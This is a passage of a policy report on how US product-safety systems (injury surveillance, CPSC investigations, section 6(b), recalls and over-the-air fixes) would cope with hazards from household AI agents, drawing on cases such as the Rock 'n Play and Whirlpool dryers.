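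If a company tries a robot in 1,000 homes for a year and nobody gets hurt, the true rate could still be three injuries per 1,000 home-years, 30 times the rate in the running example. To rule out a rate above one per 10,000 home-years, the company would need 30,000 home-years without an injury. If people report only 10 percent of injuries, it would need 300,000 home-years without a reported injury.

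The rule also holds only if the product stays the same. A company that replaces its model every month would need 360,000 homes to accumulate 30,000 home-years on one version. Even then, the result would be weak evidence about the next version.

### When an agent's error looks like a stove accident

The arithmetic holds only if staff recognise that a report is about the agent. Suppose a cook says "turn it off", meaning the stove, and the assistant turns off the music. The cook burns a hand on the pan and tells the nurse so. The hospital coordinator selects the code for a stove, and the assistant doesn't appear in the record.

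Falls would be even harder to trace. About 3.1 million emergency-department injuries in 2024 involved stairs, ramps, landings and floors, according to the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries*. If home robots that stopped in awkward places caused 1,000 of these injuries, that would be 0.03 percent of the total. A coordinator can list up to three products per injury, so the robot may also appear, but only if the patient mentioned it. If a talking toy encouraged a child to swallow a battery, the coordinator would probably record the battery.

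CPSC's *Status Report on the Internet of Things (IoT) and Consumer Product Safety* (2019) gives the example of a gas range whose maker sends out an update that disables its temperature limit. CPSC staff said they had seen very few incidents with connected products but expected more. Such injuries may have been rare, or the records may have had no good way to show them. Members of the public had proposed a marker for connected products in NEISS and on the SaferProducts.gov form. Staff were adding search keywords to their data systems, but a keyword search finds a case only if the record contains the word.

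The agency does have a form with better questions. CPSC's 2020 *Incident Investigation Assignment Instructions* tells investigators to collect the software versions on both the connected product and the phone or computer controlling it, and to explain how the connection caused the hazard. But investigators use it only when somebody already suspects the connection, and few cases are investigated at all. An owner can read a version number off a phone, but probably can't find out which AI model was running in the company's data centre when the incident happened.

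By the time an investigator calls, the product may also have changed. CPSC staff warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) that because these products constantly evolve, incidents would be hard to replicate consistently.

### Public collections of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and most reports are links to news articles. Editors decide whether a report describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one, so twenty articles about the same event count as one incident. They also record who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it and who suffered the harm. Researchers have classified some of the incidents by features such as the type of harm and the technical failure.

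The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on automation for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor collects news articles, and AI models select the relevant ones, group those about the same event and classify them by features such as severity and industry. The monitor separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could plausibly have occurred. Automation lets it cover far more news than human editors could read, but a model can misread an article or count one event as two.

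Both collections include an incident only if someone has already blamed AI for it and, usually, a journalist has found the story interesting. They would almost certainly include a robot badly injuring a child, but they would miss the cook's burned hand even if the same thing happened in a thousand kitchens.

A count of incidents is not a rate. Suppose the number of entries about home assistants doubles from 20 to 40 while the number of homes using them grows from one million to four million. A chart of the totals would show a sharp rise, although the number of entries per million homes has halved. News coverage also changes as incidents become familiar, so the first fire started by an assistant would be reported internationally, but later ones might not be reported even in the local paper.

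NEISS does not give a rate per user either, because hospitals don't know how many people own each product. But its sample has known weights, so staff can estimate how many injuries the records represent. Nobody can calculate how many unreported cases each entry represents in either AI collection.

### Would logs make agents easier to watch?

An agent's maker could avoid much of this difficulty by logging what the agent does. The company could know how many homes use each version, what the user asked for and what the agent did next. It could also search the logs from every home for the same sequence of events without waiting for a complaint. Suppose that for each injury, the agent leaves an oven on 100 times and nobody gets hurt. In a year, the million homes in the running example would produce ten reports but 10,000 such events, or about 27 a day.

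This is a strong argument, and such a search could cut the delay in detecting a hazard from months to days. But the company has to know what to search for. An oven that stays on for three hours might have been left on by mistake, or someone might be cooking a roast. Suppose seven of Alexa's roughly seven million daily smart-home actions in Japan were dangerous. A filter that caught all seven but wrongly flagged one safe action in 10,000 would raise about 700 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

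The company also holds the logs, and faster detection helps the public only if the company acts on what it finds. Hoover did not do so for years. In 2019, CPSC staff were worried that firms might silently correct defects over the internet. Detailed logs would also show exactly when a company could have known about a hazard, which gives it a reason to delete them early.

Privacy law provides a more respectable reason to delete these records. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and a US law restricts the online collection of personal information from children under 13. A record of everything a family says in its kitchen is at least as sensitive as a record of an emergency department visit, and the dispute over NEISS-R shows how strongly people object to a regulator collecting even emergency department records. Keeping only device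 actions and version numbers would be less intrusive, but without the user's words, nobody could tell whether the agent had misunderstood.

Even a complete log may not show that anyone was hurt. The company can see that the stove stayed on for 40 minutes, but the burned hand appears in the hospital's records. Connecting the two requires matching a person, an address and a time, which hospitals leave out of NEISS records.

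NEISS-R could make some of this matching possible. Feldman told Nextgov/FCW that the contractor would keep patients' contact details for up to six months so CPSC staff could investigate selected cases in depth. An investigator could then ask someone burned while cooking which AI assistant they had in the kitchen, and request its log from the company. Critics of the new system object to the contractor holding these contact details.

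## What audits show about the regulator's speed and capacity

Injury reports and company logs help only if somebody acts on them. Government auditors have measured how long the regulator takes to decide how to respond, so this stage is better documented than detection or reporting.

### What GAO found in 2020

Between November 2019 and November 2020, at the request of two senators, GAO examined how the CPSC handles defective products. The auditors compared case records from 2016 to 2019 with the agency's manual and annual targets, checked how staff had monitored recalls, and interviewed commissioners, staff, lawyers, industry groups and consumer groups.

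Of the 1,000 defect investigations active in those years, 131 ended in voluntary corrective action. The other 869 were not necessarily failures, since some were probably still open and others would have turned up no serious defect.

In 78 of the 131 cases, or 60 percent, staff took more than three months to reach a preliminary determination, and in six they took more than a year. The agency's manual recommends three months for high-risk products, and its annual target is 85 working days, or about four months. In fiscal year 2019, the agency aimed to meet that target in 65 percent of cases but met it in 12.5 percent. Officials said that a government shutdown that winter had delayed their work, and that some cases need new technical analysis or interviews with consumers. GAO objected that the agency used the same target for simple and complex cases, which made the target a poor tool for managing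 the complex ones.

The delay is much longer when a firm refuses to cooperate. Most of the CPSC's attempts to order a recall took more than a year, and one took almost seven. The product can stay on sale in the meantime, so a firm that threatens to refuse has a lot of leverage in negotiations.

Staff also did not focus on the greatest risks. Under the manual, they were supposed to give each new case a tentative hazard grade so that the most dangerous ones got help first, but officials said they relied on managers' experience instead. After a recall, staff are supposed to check that shops have taken the product off the shelves. In two recalls with the same hazard class and similar numbers of units and injuries, they made 70 checks for one and 11 for the other. A recall of about 87,000 units with 11 reported injuries got no checks. A quarter of firms sent in fewer than half of the monthly progress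 reports they owed, and one report covered ten months.

### Faster figures since the audit

GAO made five recommendations and has closed all of them as implemented. The CPSC issued guidance in January 2021 on how many checks each recall needs. In 2022 it began ranking open cases in four priority levels and running a monthly report on overdue progress reports. Since June 2023, managers have reviewed a monthly list of high-priority cases open for 180 days or more.

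The fifth recommendation was to find measures of a recall's success besides the correction rate, which misses people who throw a cheap product away. Staff tried counting injuries after recalls but could not tell which ones involved the recalled hazard. They now plan to count visits to firms' recall web pages, which can show some awareness but not whether anyone stopped using the product.

The timing figures have improved. According to CPSC's *Agency Financial Report* (2026), staff met the 85-day target in 84 percent of cases in fiscal year 2024 and nearly 91 percent in 2025. They also met the next target, 90 days from preliminary determination to an outcome, in 97.4 percent of cases.

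Much of this improvement is probably real, but the comparison overstates it. The 2019 figure was unusually low because of the shutdown. The second target has also become easier to meet. In 2019, staff could meet it only by accepting a firm's corrective action, and now they can also meet it by issuing a public notice of the hazard, even if no owner gets a refund or repair. The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) also describes problems in verifying the agency's performance measures. The measured time starts only when staff open a case, so it leaves out the firm's own delay in reporting, which was much longer than the agency's in the fined cases.

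### Section 6(b) and the right to comment

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act generally requires the CPSC to notify a product's maker and allow at least 15 days for comment before publishing information that identifies the maker. Staff must take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair. If the maker objects and the agency decides to publish anyway, the agency must give another five days' notice, and the maker can ask a court to block publication.

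When a firm discloses information under its duty to report, the CPSC generally must also keep it confidential until the agency files a complaint against the firm, accepts a corrective action plan or gets the firm's permission. The CPSC can shorten or skip these steps if it finds that public health and safety require it, and the comment procedure doesn't apply if staff have good reason to think that a product breaks a mandatory safety rule.

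These rules make the firm's consent valuable to the regulator. The quickest way to warn the public is often a joint announcement, which the firm helps write. A firm can offer to agree quickly in return for milder wording, or for advice on correct use instead of a recall. Officials and outside stakeholders told GAO that meeting the requirement may delay agreement on the wording of recall notices.

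There is a good case for section 6(b), though. Many of the reports the CPSC receives are unverified, and some name the wrong product. A government warning carries more weight than an online review, and a mistaken one could ruin a small firm before anyone corrected it. Confidentiality may also encourage firms to report early, before they fully understand a problem. In the 1970s, consumer groups asked the agency for its records of television accidents, and manufacturers argued that the raw reports would mislead people. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that section 6(b) applied even to requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

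### The Rock 'n Play

In 2009 Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, a padded sleeper that held a baby at an incline. In May 2018 the CPSC warned parents that infants had died in inclined sleepers after rolling over, but it did not name a brand.

The agency first named the Rock 'n Play in a joint warning with Fisher-Price on 5 April 2019. They reported ten deaths since 2015, all of infants aged three months or older who had rolled over while unrestrained. They told parents to stop using the sleeper at three months or once a baby could roll over, but did not announce a recall.

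Three days later Consumer Reports, a US consumer magazine, linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths, including those of babies under three months. It knew about some of the deaths only because the CPSC had mistakenly sent it unredacted records. On 12 April, a week after the joint warning, Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers.

The gap between 10 and 32 shows why firms and regulators argue about accuracy. The joint warning covered only deaths that fitted one pattern, while the magazine counted every death it could link to the sleeper. Nobody could say exactly how many deaths the incline had caused, since some babies die suddenly in ordinary cots too, and Fisher-Price maintained that the product was safe when parents followed the instructions. But the published number mattered, because parents of a two-month-old would have taken the first warning to mean that their baby was safe.

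Both counts were far too low. By January 2023 the CPSC knew of about 100 deaths in the sleeper. It had learned of at least 70 of them after the recall, including at least eight that happened after the recall. Roughly 60 babies had therefore died before the recall without the agency knowing of any link to the Rock 'n Play, about twice as many as it knew about at the time. Both a faster decision and better detection would have saved lives.

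The Sunshine in Product Safety Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would have loosened section 6(b). According to the recall-services company Sedgwick (2022), the bill would have let the agency issue warnings without giving manufacturers a say in what it disclosed. It did not become law, and the agency's current leadership says no change is needed. CPSC (2026) denies operating under a "gag rule" and points to its record number of unilateral warnings, which it issues without a firm's agreement.

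GAO counted two unilateral press releases between 2010 and October 2019, then four the next year. By 2025 there were about 119. The law had not changed, so the earlier restraint was largely a choice. At the time of the audit, three of the four commissioners supported such warnings, while the fourth worried that staff could use them to embarrass firms or gain leverage.

It is less clear how the agency would fare against a determined opponent. Many of the recent warnings probably concern overseas sellers that never answer its letters and have little reason to sue. The main providers of household AI agents are large American companies with legal departments, which would be harder to take on.

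### A year with one commissioner

The CPSC normally has up to five commissioners and needs three for a quorum. In May 2025, President Trump removed its three Democratic commissioners, as Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum* (2026) recounts. A federal judge reinstated them on 13 June, but on 23 July the Supreme Court allowed their removal while the case continued, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*. In August one of the two remaining Republicans, Douglas Dziak, resigned, leaving only the acting chairman, Peter Feldman. Before Dziak left, the two voted to delegate almost all of the commission's powers to the chairman.

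On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal at will. CPSC's *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman Regarding the Supreme Court's Decision* (2026) predicted that the removed commissioners' lawsuit would now fail. An appeals court ruled against them on 22 September (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members*, 2026), and the trial judge closed the case on 30 November (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026).

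By then the agency had a quorum again. Karen Sessions joined in August 2026 and Brien Lorenze, the agency's former executive director, joined on 8 September, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). The agency would lose its quorum if any of the three members left. Feldman's term ran out in October 2026, but he may stay for up to a year without a new appointment. He was still acting chairman on 28 October, when CPSC (2026) announced a speech he had given.

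Ordinary recalls continued while the CPSC lacked a quorum, but the agency could not issue subpoenas, a power that Morrison Foerster says the commission generally cannot delegate. For just over a year, the CPSC therefore had no ready way to compel a firm to hand over documents or testimony.

The agency also lost staff, with headcount falling from 525 to 445 in fiscal year 2025, according to the CPSC Office of Inspector General. Support offices such as finance and personnel shrank by over 20 percent, and field and laboratory staff by about 8 percent. CPSC's *Performance Budget Request to Congress* (2025) asked for $135 million and 459 staff for 2026, down from $151 million in 2025. It also proposed moving the agency's work into the health department, which would take an act of Congress. The 2027 request was again for $135 million and 459 staff, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget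 Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026), though actual headcount had already dropped below 459.

Meanwhile, the CPSC received more than 681,000 reports of harm in fiscal year 2025, up from 509,000 the year before. The 2024 total comes to about 970 reports per employee using the headcount at the start of 2025, before the cuts, and the 2025 total comes to about 1,530 using the headcount at the end of that year. Software can sort many of these reports, but people still have to investigate the serious ones.

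### Do more notices mean faster action?

Despite having fewer staff, CPSC published more notices than ever in 2025. It counted 542 recalls and warnings, 32 percent more than the year before. Product Safety Letter's *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (2026), an independent opinion piece, counted 422 recalls and estimated that there would have been 541 if every firm named in a warning had agreed to a recall. That estimate almost exactly matches CPSC's total, so most of the apparent disagreement about 2025 comes from whether warnings are included. Earlier figures, such as the 219 recalls that U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2022) reported for 2021, often leave them out.

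| Year | Recalls | Warnings | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2019 | 259 | Not included | | GAO |
| 2021 | 219 | Not included | | U.S. PIRG Education Fund |
| 2024 | 305 | About 64, by subtraction | 369 | Public Interest Network for recalls, CPSC for the total |
| 2025 | 422 | About 119, by subtraction | 541 | Product Safety Letter |
| 2025 | Not separated | Not separated | 542 | CPSC |

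On these figures, recalls rose by 38 percent between 2024 and 2025, while warnings nearly doubled. However, an increase of 32 percent to 542 implies about 411 notices in 2024, not 369, perhaps because the agency used different dates or categories. The record also depends on the definition, since a CPSC spokesman put the annual number of recalls at roughly 450 in 2008.

Published counts of recalled units conflict. CPSC says that firms recalled about 26 million products in 2025, compared with a yearly average of 15.9 million under the previous administration. But ConsumerAffairs' *Dangerous products still slipping into homes, as recalls surge to 18-year high* reports more than 83 million for 2024 alone, which by itself would bring a four-year average above 20 million. The two sources must be counting different things.

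These numbers don't measure speed. An agency could publish more notices because it works faster, because more dangerous products are on sale or because it is clearing old cases. At least one of the largest recalls of 2025 was an old case. It covered about five million above-ground swimming pools, roughly a fifth of the units recalled that year. The pools had straps around the outside that children could climb, and nine children had drowned, the first in 2007. This recall doesn't show that the agency now catches new hazards quickly.

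A warning also does less than a recall, because it tells people to stop using a product but usually leaves the owner to bear the loss. Warnings suit cases where the seller has vanished or refuses to pay, but a rising share of them would leave more owners without a remedy.

Former officials are much more pessimistic about the agency's condition than its leaders are. In CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died*, two former commissioners say that the cuts are hurting consumers. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports former staff members' fears that the agency is weaker than ever. The timing figures don't yet support these concerns for the cases the agency opens. But a shortage of investigators could also mean that some hazards are never picked for investigation, and the targets don't cover those.

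### What an agent investigation would need

To investigate an assistant that sometimes leaves ovens on, CPSC staff would need the company's logs, the old version of the model, a way to run that version thousands of times under realistic conditions, and people able to judge the quality of the company's own tests. The company has nearly all of this, so the subpoena power that the CPSC regained in September 2026 would matter more than it does in investigations of ovens.

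The evidence on the agency's own expertise is mixed and mostly indirect. Its staff have published work on AI in consumer products since 2021, but the CPSC Office of Inspector General reported in December 2025 that the agency had not made full use of its options for recruiting and keeping IT professionals, and that its IT resources could not meet current and future demands. That finding concerns internal systems and is weak evidence about the engineers who test products, but an agency that struggles to hire IT staff will probably also struggle to hire people who can evaluate a language model.

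CPSC's plans for AI have mainly been about using it. Its 2026 budget request describes a new analytics centre that would help staff spot unsafe products and illegal shipments. The request also lists laboratory upgrades, including climate chambers, humidity controls and a tank for testing pool drain covers. These are sensible purchases for testing the products that cause most injuries now, but they would do little to help test an AI assistant's behaviour.

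Security could be a further obstacle, because an investigator would need records of what families said in their homes. The Inspector General found that the agency still lacked an effective information security programme, although it had closed 23 earlier recommendations. The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) still lists a recommendation, first made in 2016, that the agency keep an inventory of its own software. A company could reasonably cite these findings to resist a request for logs. According to CPSC, by October 2026 the Inspector General saw progress in management and in modernising injury surveillance, but still named IT security and resources as challenges.

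The CPSC already uses outside contractors for difficult technical analysis, according to GAO, and a contractor could test a model if the company provided access. AI tools could also help a small staff read logs. But GAO found that cases needing new technical analysis were among the slowest, and the first investigations of household agents would all need it.

Even if staff met the 85-day target, a company that updated its assistant every month would release about four new versions before they reached a preliminary determination. When the CPSC proposed to name the assistant in a public warning, the company could use its 15 days under section 6(b) to object that the warning described software no longer in anyone's home. The objection might be accurate, and staff would have to test the current version too to answer it.

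## What consumers do when a product is recalled

A recalled product remains a hazard in the home until its owner acts, however quickly the firm and regulator agree on the recall. Most owners never claim the remedy. Official figures count only repairs, refunds and replacements, so it is harder to say how many of these owners are still in danger.

### Three measurements of the correction rate

CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018) include the broadest analysis by CPSC staff, who presented it in July 2017. Across 865 closed defect cases, firms had corrected 65 percent of the units distributed.

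The 65 percent figure includes stock that never left the warehouse or the shop. For units in consumers' hands, the rate was about 6 percent. If makers and shops corrected at least 90 percent of their own stock, then roughly two thirds of the recalled units had not yet reached a home. The 65 percent therefore mostly measures how well firms correct their own stock.

The consumer rate rose with price, from 4 percent for products under $20 to about 32 percent for those costing $10,000 or more. Products priced between $1,000 and $4,999 were an exception, with a rate of 15 percent, because of a single recall of 1.6 million units. Without that recall, their rate would have been 33 percent.

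There is less evidence on remedies. Carol Cave, the CPSC official who gave the talk, said that owners seemed to respond to a choice of remedies, but she did not give separate rates for refunds, repairs and replacements. Repairs are also hard to count, since the agency knows how many people asked for a repair kit but not how many installed it.

Nancy Cowles of Kids In Danger, a US child-safety charity, pointed out at the workshop that recalls with a poor response tend to stay open, so a sample of closed cases overrepresents successful recalls. The numbers also come from the firms' own progress reports, which nearly 40 percent of firms did not submit consistently, according to GAO. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, places the cases in fiscal years 2014 to 2016, but Cave said 2013 to 2016, which is probably right because the recall of 1.6 million units dates from 2013.

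CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012), an earlier study of how owners hear about recalls, used firms' monthly reports on 32 recalls of cribs and strollers, covering more than 13 million units. Staff estimated from children's ages and second-hand use that only 6.3 million were still in use. Firms had corrected 15 percent of the units sold, or 20 percent after that adjustment, and about 25 percent of presumed users had contacted the firm.

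The 25 percent is an average across recalls, not weighted by their size. Dividing the 1.2 million inquiries by the 6.3 million units in use gives 19 percent, and some people probably inquired more than once. The firms' records were also poor. Some customers reported hearing by phone or letter from firms that had reported no calls or letters.

The third figure comes from Kids In Danger's *Recall Reality* (2024), which examined children's products recalled in 2022. The charity requested progress reports on 96 recalls and received usable ones for 34. On average, firms had corrected 22 percent of the units that consumers held. Counting all units, correction rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Firms had used section 6(b) to black out the data on another 23 recalls, which were much larger on average. These included a recall of 2.2 million baby rockers, while the usable reports included one on a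 recall of 84 baby mirrors.

Those gaps probably make the 22 percent too high. In 1978 the CPSC analysed 97 recalls and found that those of more than 100,000 units were likely to be very ineffective, according to the agency's *Recall Effectiveness Research* (2003), a literature review by outside consultants.

| Source | Recalls | Corrected share of consumers' units | Effect of large recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
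| CPSC (2017 talk) | 865 defect cases | About 6% | Large recalls dominate |
| CPSC (2012 study) | 32 crib and stroller recalls | 15%, or 20% of units in use | Each recall counts about equally |
| Kids In Danger | 34 recalls of children's products | 22% | Each recall counts about equally |

The rise from 6 to 22 percent is weak evidence that consumers have become more responsive, because the studies cover different products and calculate the average differently.

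### What the correction rate leaves out

The correction rate does not count owners who throw a cheap product away. At the 2017 workshop, the industry lawyer Charles Samuels called the rate the wrong measure for this reason. He argued that the CPSC should start from the number of products still in use and allow for owners who discard a product, repair it themselves or use it differently.

In a CPSC survey about hair dryers lined with asbestos, which the agency reported in 1980, far more people stopped using the product than took the remedy. About 32 respondents checked their dryer and found asbestos. Of the 27 who stopped using it, five took the remedy, nine threw the dryer away and 13 put it aside. The correction rate for this group was about 16 percent, although 85 percent had stopped using the product.

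But those were only the owners who had checked their dryers. Most dryer owners knew about the asbestos, and 56 percent of those who knew never checked. If they were as likely to own an affected dryer as those who did check, about 41 more respondents had one and kept using it. That would make 73 affected owners, of whom 63 percent were still in danger and 37 percent were not. Only 7 percent took the remedy, so the correction rate badly understates the recall's success.

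Kids In Danger treats the 78 percent of recalled children's products that were not corrected as still in consumers' hands, which is the error Samuels complained of. Some had surely been thrown away. Others were in attics, where they are safe only until someone brings them down again. About 37 percent of cribs are hand-me-downs or second-hand purchases, and the new owner may never have seen the recall notice. Of the 865 cases in the CPSC's analysis, three involved deaths after the recall announcement.

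### What persuades owners to act

The evidence is strongest for notifying buyers directly. In the CPSC's 865 cases, the consumer correction rate was about 50 percent when the firm contacted buyers directly and 6 percent when it relied on a press release. Some of that difference comes from the kinds of products involved. The CPSC allows a recall without a full press release only if the firm can reach all or nearly all of its buyers, which is easiest when it has sold a few expensive items. A former CPSC employee described one such recall, of $8,000 bicycle frames with 425 buyers.

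Better comparisons also favour direct notice, but by a smaller margin. In a 1981 survey of 850 owners of gas water heaters, 57 percent of those who had heard of a recall only through the media checked their heater, compared with 74 percent of those who also got a letter. In an experiment for the European Commission (2021), consumers were considerably more likely to look at and act on a recall message that came to them directly.

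Firms can only write to people they can identify, and the crib and stroller makers had tried to contact only a small share of their customers. Product registration helps. After 1993, when US law began to require a postage-paid registration card with every child car seat, the registration rate rose from 3 percent to an average of 27 percent. The repair rate for recalled seats rose much less, from 13.8 to 21.5 percent. Even for cars, whose owners are all on record, only about 72 percent of recalled vehicles were getting repaired, according to a panellist at a 2003 CPSC meeting.

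The wording of a notice matters too, although the evidence is mostly about what people expect they would do. In *Consumer voices on product recall* (2014), a study by the British charity Electrical Safety First, 77 percent of people said they would be more likely to act if they knew the danger. Patty Davis, who ran the CPSC's communications in 2017, advised firms to recall the furnace rather than the faulty part inside it, because owners know their furnace's brand but not its parts. Firms in the EU have had to use a standard recall notice since 13 December 2024, according to CosmeticOBS's *The European Commission publishes its template for a recall notice* (2024).

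Claiming the remedy can also be difficult. Murray (2024), in *Too Much to Recall*, graded the 167 US recalls in 2023 that offered a refund and found needless obstacles in 87 of them. Target asked customers to return candles, some of which had cost $3, by post or in person. Carhartt, by contrast, refunded $70 trousers to anyone who cut off the dangerous cord and sent a photo. Fisher-Price gave cash for the Rock 'n Play only to people who had bought it in the previous six months, and vouchers to everyone else. Murray did not measure how many owners gave up because of such obstacles.

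The European researchers found that people are more likely to take part in a recall if the product is expensive, durable or seems risky to them. Younger, socially disadvantaged and less safety-conscious consumers are less likely to take part, especially if it takes time. Perceived risk is not the same as actual risk, however. In the CPSC's data, products for which staff had made a preliminary determination of a hazard had lower correction rates than Fast Track products, probably because those cases take longer and the recall reaches owners later. The 1978 analysis found that recalls tended to fail when a product had been in distribution for over five years. If that explanation is right, slow detection and slow decisions prolong the hazard and also reduce the response to the recall.

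### Whirlpool's tumble dryers

Few recalls are as well documented as that of the tumble dryers Whirlpool sold in Britain. In early 2015, months after buying the appliance maker Indesit, Whirlpool found that lint in some Indesit dryers could build up, fall onto the heater and catch fire. The fault affected more than five million machines, according to the *BEIS Review of Whirlpool's Tumble Dryer Modification Programme* by the UK regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS). Wired-Gov's *Urgent action needed over ongoing risk from faulty electrical goods* (2018) reported that Members of Parliament had linked the defect to at least 750 fires since 2004.

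In September 2015, Whirlpool began a campaign to repair the tumble dryers in people's homes. The local authority overseeing the company had rated the risk as low and agreed to the campaign. It was January 2017 before the authority made Whirlpool tell owners to unplug unrepaired dryers and stop using them, according to OPSS's *Whirlpool Tumble Dryers Review*.

By January 2018 Whirlpool had contacted four million customers directly and repaired or replaced 1.7 million dryers, according to the BBC's *Product safety flaws 'exposed by Whirlpool danger dryers'*. That is about a third of the affected machines. Whirlpool put its success rate at 60 percent, which makes sense only if it excluded dryers that owners had already scrapped. The result was still unusually good for a recall, but responses had fallen sharply and about a million unrepaired dryers remained in use.

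The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) found some of the reasons owners did not get the repair. In Whirlpool's research, 19 percent of consumers knew about the repair but did not feel compelled to get it. When OPSS staff posed as customers in May 2018, retailers and Whirlpool gave them the wrong safety advice in 89 percent of cases. Whirlpool executives told a House of Commons committee in July 2019 that 80,000 known owners had not responded to 15 messages.

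Whirlpool also told the committee that about 500,000 unrepaired dryers remained. The chair, Rachel Reeves, asked how the number had halved since November 2017 when the company had dealt with only 45,000. Whirlpool replied that the dryers were old and many owners must have replaced them. That may well be true, but it means over 90 percent of the apparent progress was based on an assumption about how long dryers last.

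By then, Tolhurst, the consumer minister, had told Parliament that OPSS intended to order a recall of up to 800,000 machines (*2019 Statement on Whirlpool Tumble Dryers*, 2019). Whirlpool launched a recall in July. Owners could have a free replacement, a cheap upgrade, a repair with a £50 voucher, or a refund of £35 to £150, according to kbbreview's *Whirlpool confirms recall plan for fire-risk tumble-dryers*.

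By October 2021 Whirlpool had resolved 126,975 cases, according to OPSS's *Whirlpool tumble dryer recall update* (2021), which relies on the company's unverified data. Of these owners, 11 percent chose the repair and 84 percent took a new machine through a free replacement or an upgrade. The pace roughly doubled, from about 2,250 dryers a month before the recall to 4,700 a month during it. The better offer, a new advertising campaign and the news of a government order probably all helped.

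| Date | Step | Unrepaired dryers in homes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Repair campaign begins | Unknown, out of more than 5 million made |
| November 2017 | Two years into the campaign | About 1 million |
| February 2019 | Whirlpool's estimate, reported by Which?'s *Dryer fire victims slam government's Whirlpool tumble dryer report* (2019) | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| July 2019 | Recall begins | About 500,000, with estimates from 250,000 to 800,000 |
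| October 2021 | Last published recall figures | About 373,000 by subtraction, less any that owners had scrapped |

Six years into the recall, perhaps a few hundred thousand of the dryers were still in homes, despite a large direct-mail campaign and the offer of a free new dryer. The uncertainty about the original number of dryers is larger than the number the recall corrected.

### Reaching the owner of an AI agent

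A company that runs a household AI agent has two advantages over Whirlpool. Most agents need an account, so the company can contact the account holder even if nobody filled in a registration card. It can also see which devices still connect to its servers, which would give it a count of most devices in use, excluding those that work offline. It could then use that count as the denominator for a correction rate, as Samuels wanted.

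With better contact, owners would hear of a recall sooner, but Whirlpool's 80,000 silent customers suggest that not everyone would act. The account holder may also be the wrong person to notify. If a woman sets up a speaker for her father, she will get the email, but he is the one using the oven. Davis's advice about the furnace also applies. Few owners know which AI model their speaker uses, so a notice about a model version would mean little to them. The notice would have to name the speaker and describe what might go wrong.

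Some people will understand the notice but keep using the agent because they depend on it. CPSC staff list the loss of a product's usefulness among the factors that discourage owners from acting on a recall. Someone with a faulty tumble dryer can hang up the washing, but a blind person who runs the cooker by voice, or someone who needs a robot's help to get out of bed, could lose the ability to live alone.

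Two of the best responses among the CPSC's 865 cases seem to contradict this. Both were to recalls of emergency-call transmitters, which people use to summon help. Each recall covered about 200,000 units, and the correction rates were very high. The firms had every customer's contact details, and the fault was that the device might not work in an emergency, so owners who complied got back the protection they relied on. By contrast, the owner of an agent that usually works well but sometimes leaves the stove on could lose its help by complying with a recall.

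No study here measured how often people who depend on a home agent for help refuse a recall remedy, but the remedy would clearly have to keep that help available in the meantime. Whirlpool took an average of 42 days to resolve a case after the owner registered, which is a long time for someone who can't get out of bed to go without help. A company could lend a substitute or, if the fault were in the stove control, turn off only that feature and leave emergency calls working. It could make that change remotely without asking, but it would then be deciding for the owner whether the fault or the loss of the feature was the greater risk.

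## What recalls carried out by software show

Remote correction, in which a company changes a product over the internet, doesn't depend on owners responding, the step at which most recalls fail. Makers of smoke alarms, washing machines and cars have used it, and their recalls give some idea of how much delay it avoids.

### Two household recalls

On 15 November 2013, Nest Labs began selling the Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that can connect to the internet. Owners could silence some alerts by waving an arm near it. Nest found in laboratory tests that movement near the alarm during a real fire could also trigger this feature and delay the siren. On 3 April 2014, Nest stopped sales and disabled the feature remotely. The recall of about 440,000 alarms came on 21 May, according to CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014). Nest had received no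 reports of injuries or damage.

Connected alarms were therefore safe 139 days after the first sale and 48 days before the recall. Alarms that had never been online kept the fault until their owners connected them or changed the setting. CPSC told even owners of connected alarms to open the app and check that the button for the feature was greyed out.

In December 2022, Samsung recalled about 663,500 top-loading washing machines whose control panels could short-circuit and overheat. The models had been on sale since June 2021, and Samsung had already received 51 reports of smoking, melting, overheating or fire, according to CPSC. Ten of the reports involved property damage, and three people had reported injuries from inhaling smoke.

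Washers that were already online downloaded the repair automatically. If a Wi-Fi washer was not connected, Samsung's *Important Software Update Instructions for Recall of Certain Top-Load Washers* told its owner to install an app, create an account, and use a 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi network whose name contained only letters and numbers. A phone's hotspot would not work. The owner then had to leave the washer off for 30 minutes, turn it on and off again, and wait about an hour. Owners of washers without Wi-Fi had to stop using them and ask for a free plug-in dongle that carried the update.

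Samsung called this the first over-the-air recall remedy in the home appliance industry, but an earlier smoke alarm recall had also used one. Samsung's claim is true only if smoke alarms don't count as appliances. The remedy was easier than the one for the company's 2016 recall of 2.8 million top-loading washers, whose tops could come off during a spin cycle. Software couldn't reinforce the lids, so those owners needed a technician's visit or a new machine.

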